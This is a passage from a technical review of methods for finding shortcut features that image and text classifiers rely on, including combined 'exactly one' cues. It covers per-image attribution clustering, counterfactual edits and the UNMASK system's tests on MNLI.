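One ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the comparison for each image separately and then groups images with similar results. It uses k-means, which puts each image in one group, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows an image to show several patterns at once. On five datasets, including bird photographs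 and skin lesions, the groups had different error rates, so a developer could use them to decide which images to inspect first.

The maps mark a region as part of the shortcut if the suspect and attribute networks both rank it higher than the balanced network's ranking would predict, or if both rank it lower. A marked region may therefore be one that both networks make little use of.

Both methods need labels for the sensitive attribute and enough data to train a balanced network. They confirm that a network relies on an attribute someone has named, and they locate the evidence for it in the image. They might show that the network uses two regions, but they give each region a single rank, which can't show how the two combine. Neither method's published tests include a planted nonlinear shortcut.

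### Looking for the combination inside the network

A network that uses a combination has to compute it somewhere between input and output. The "exactly one" rule needs only two hidden ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. If h₁ receives x₁ + x₂ and h₂ receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, then h₁ − 2h₂ gives the right output in all four cases. Since h₂ is active only when both words are present, someone reading the texts that activate it could discover the pair.

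Large networks seldom keep their features in separate units like this. To separate them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. A shortcut based on two words could in principle appear as one entry in the dictionary. But the autoencoder learns to rebuild activity accurately, so it may have no entry for that combination. Even if it does, someone would still have to notice the entry among thousands.

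A developer who can already label images with and without the cue can more easily find the direction in a layer that separates them, as TCAV does. Delzer and Bender tested a correction method that finds such a direction and retrains the network to ignore it. With correct labels, it raised accuracy on the asymmetric version of the brightness dataset from 68% to 92%, averaged over the four groups formed by class and cue. For gender, average accuracy rose by only about two percentage points in either version, although accuracy on the worst group rose by 18 points in one version and 26 in the other. A single direction may capture a cue with many parts less completely than a simple one. Because the developer must name the cue beforehand, these methods can at best confirm that the network uses a particular combination of features.

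Interaction scores can also be applied to a network's internal parts. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on the attention heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as it answered exam questions. Heads in the same layer interacted more strongly in the deeper layers. The scores identify which heads work together, but a developer would still need to find out which words those heads respond to.

### Editing the suspected cue

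Bilodeau and colleagues proved that many single-feature scores can be no better than guessing. They recommend running the model many times on inputs chosen for the question at hand. Testing two cues requires all four versions of an input: with both cues, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither.

Removing one cue at a time isn't enough. It misses a rule in which either cue will do, and it can mislead when the model outputs 1 only if exactly one of two cues, A and B, is present. Under that second rule, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0 in texts with A alone and raises it from 0 to 1 in texts with both. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the average change is zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the model ignores A.

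Newer tools automate the editing but still test one cue at a time. In *Hide and Seek*, by Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), the user names a visual concept. The program uses a separate image-and-text model to find 50 pictures of the concept, hides the matching parts of each picture, and measures the change in the output of the model under test. The results suggested, for example, that several captioning models associated ties and toasters with men, and cakes and hair dryers with women. However, the user has to think of each concept to test, and would have to hide two concepts both separately and together to detect a combination.

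Other programs search for an edit that changes the prediction, so the developer doesn't have to propose a cue. The image generator used in counterfactual knowledge distillation, the most consistent correction method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, works this way. In one case, it made the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder and left the mouth alone, which showed that the network was using the watermark. The generator tries to change one feature per edit and to find a different feature each time. If the network used an "exactly one" rule, adding B would change the prediction in one direction for images with A and in the opposite direction for images without it. A developer who compared the edits could discover the rule from these opposite effects.

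When Delzer and Bender retrained the networks with these edits, average accuracy on the gender datasets rose from 73% to 79% and from 76% to 87%. No other correction method gained more than about two and a half points there. But the procedure made four edits for every image, and a teacher had to judge whether each edited image still belonged to its original class. In the study, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. A developer would need an expert to judge the edits for thousands of images.

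### Did UNMASK find a combined shortcut?

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK system can both propose and test combinations of features, because it writes each suspected cue as a short piece of code. The code can check for one word, two words, a relation between sentences or a word count.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, first reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests patterns. On MNLI, it suggested 625. After removing duplicates and faulty code, UNMASK ran the remaining 172 patterns on 5,000 training examples. It kept those associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, then selected the ten with the best scores.

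GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the relation between the sentences had not changed. A person reviewed 100 of the accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a set of online comments, and agreed with 94. UNMASK counts a classifier as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

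Three of the six patterns that both BERT and RoBERTa relied on concern word overlap, which is hard to show in a heatmap. Four of the nine patterns that BERT relied on combine conditions on the two sentences, and all four are associated with contradiction. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of contradiction when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Condition | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | Models that relied on it |
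|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | 5.6 | 8.6 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Both sentences contain a word such as "all" or "never", and exactly one contains a negative word of this kind | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
| The premise contains "there", "was", "is" or "are", and the hypothesis contains "no" or "none" | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| The premise contains "and", "but" or "however", and the hypothesis contains "never" or "always" | 3.4 | 6.7 | BERT |

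The condition in the top row has the same form as the two-word table, with a sentence's negative words in place of each single word. UNMASK could test this condition by treating it as one property, which keeps the opposite effects of its parts from canceling out in the average.

This still doesn't prove that either model learned an "exactly one" rule. A negative word in the hypothesis is a well-known cue for contradiction, and a model that used only that cue would also change its prediction when an edit removed the word. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test the parts of each condition separately. The third row is especially doubtful as a combination, since "is" and "was" occur in so many premises that "no" in the hypothesis may explain the result by itself.

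A developer could settle this by comparing sentence pairs with a negative word in neither sentence, in the premise only, in the hypothesis only, and in both. A model that follows the rule should be less likely to answer "contradiction" when both sentences contain a negative word than when only the hypothesis does. But adding "never" usually changes what a sentence means, so a model that relies on meaning might show the same pattern. Planted nonsense words would avoid this problem, but UNMASK's published tests don't include any.

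UNMASK's negative results also warrant some caution. The rejected pattern, which pairs "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as some of the accepted ones. The test had only 27 distinct examples, too few to rule out a real effect. In film reviews, neither "superb" nor any other sentiment pattern passed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to recognise. Alternatively, the rest of the review may have been enough to keep the prediction unchanged.

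Of the methods tested on text here, UNMASK comes closest to discovering a combined shortcut across a whole dataset, but it can only test patterns that its language model, GPT-4o, suggests. GPT-4o was given 40 examples at a time and instructed to look for recurring surface patterns. It is quite likely to suggest a pattern such as negation in only one of the two sentences. If two unrelated words predicted the label only in combination, GPT-4o would probably not suggest them, so the pair would never be tested.
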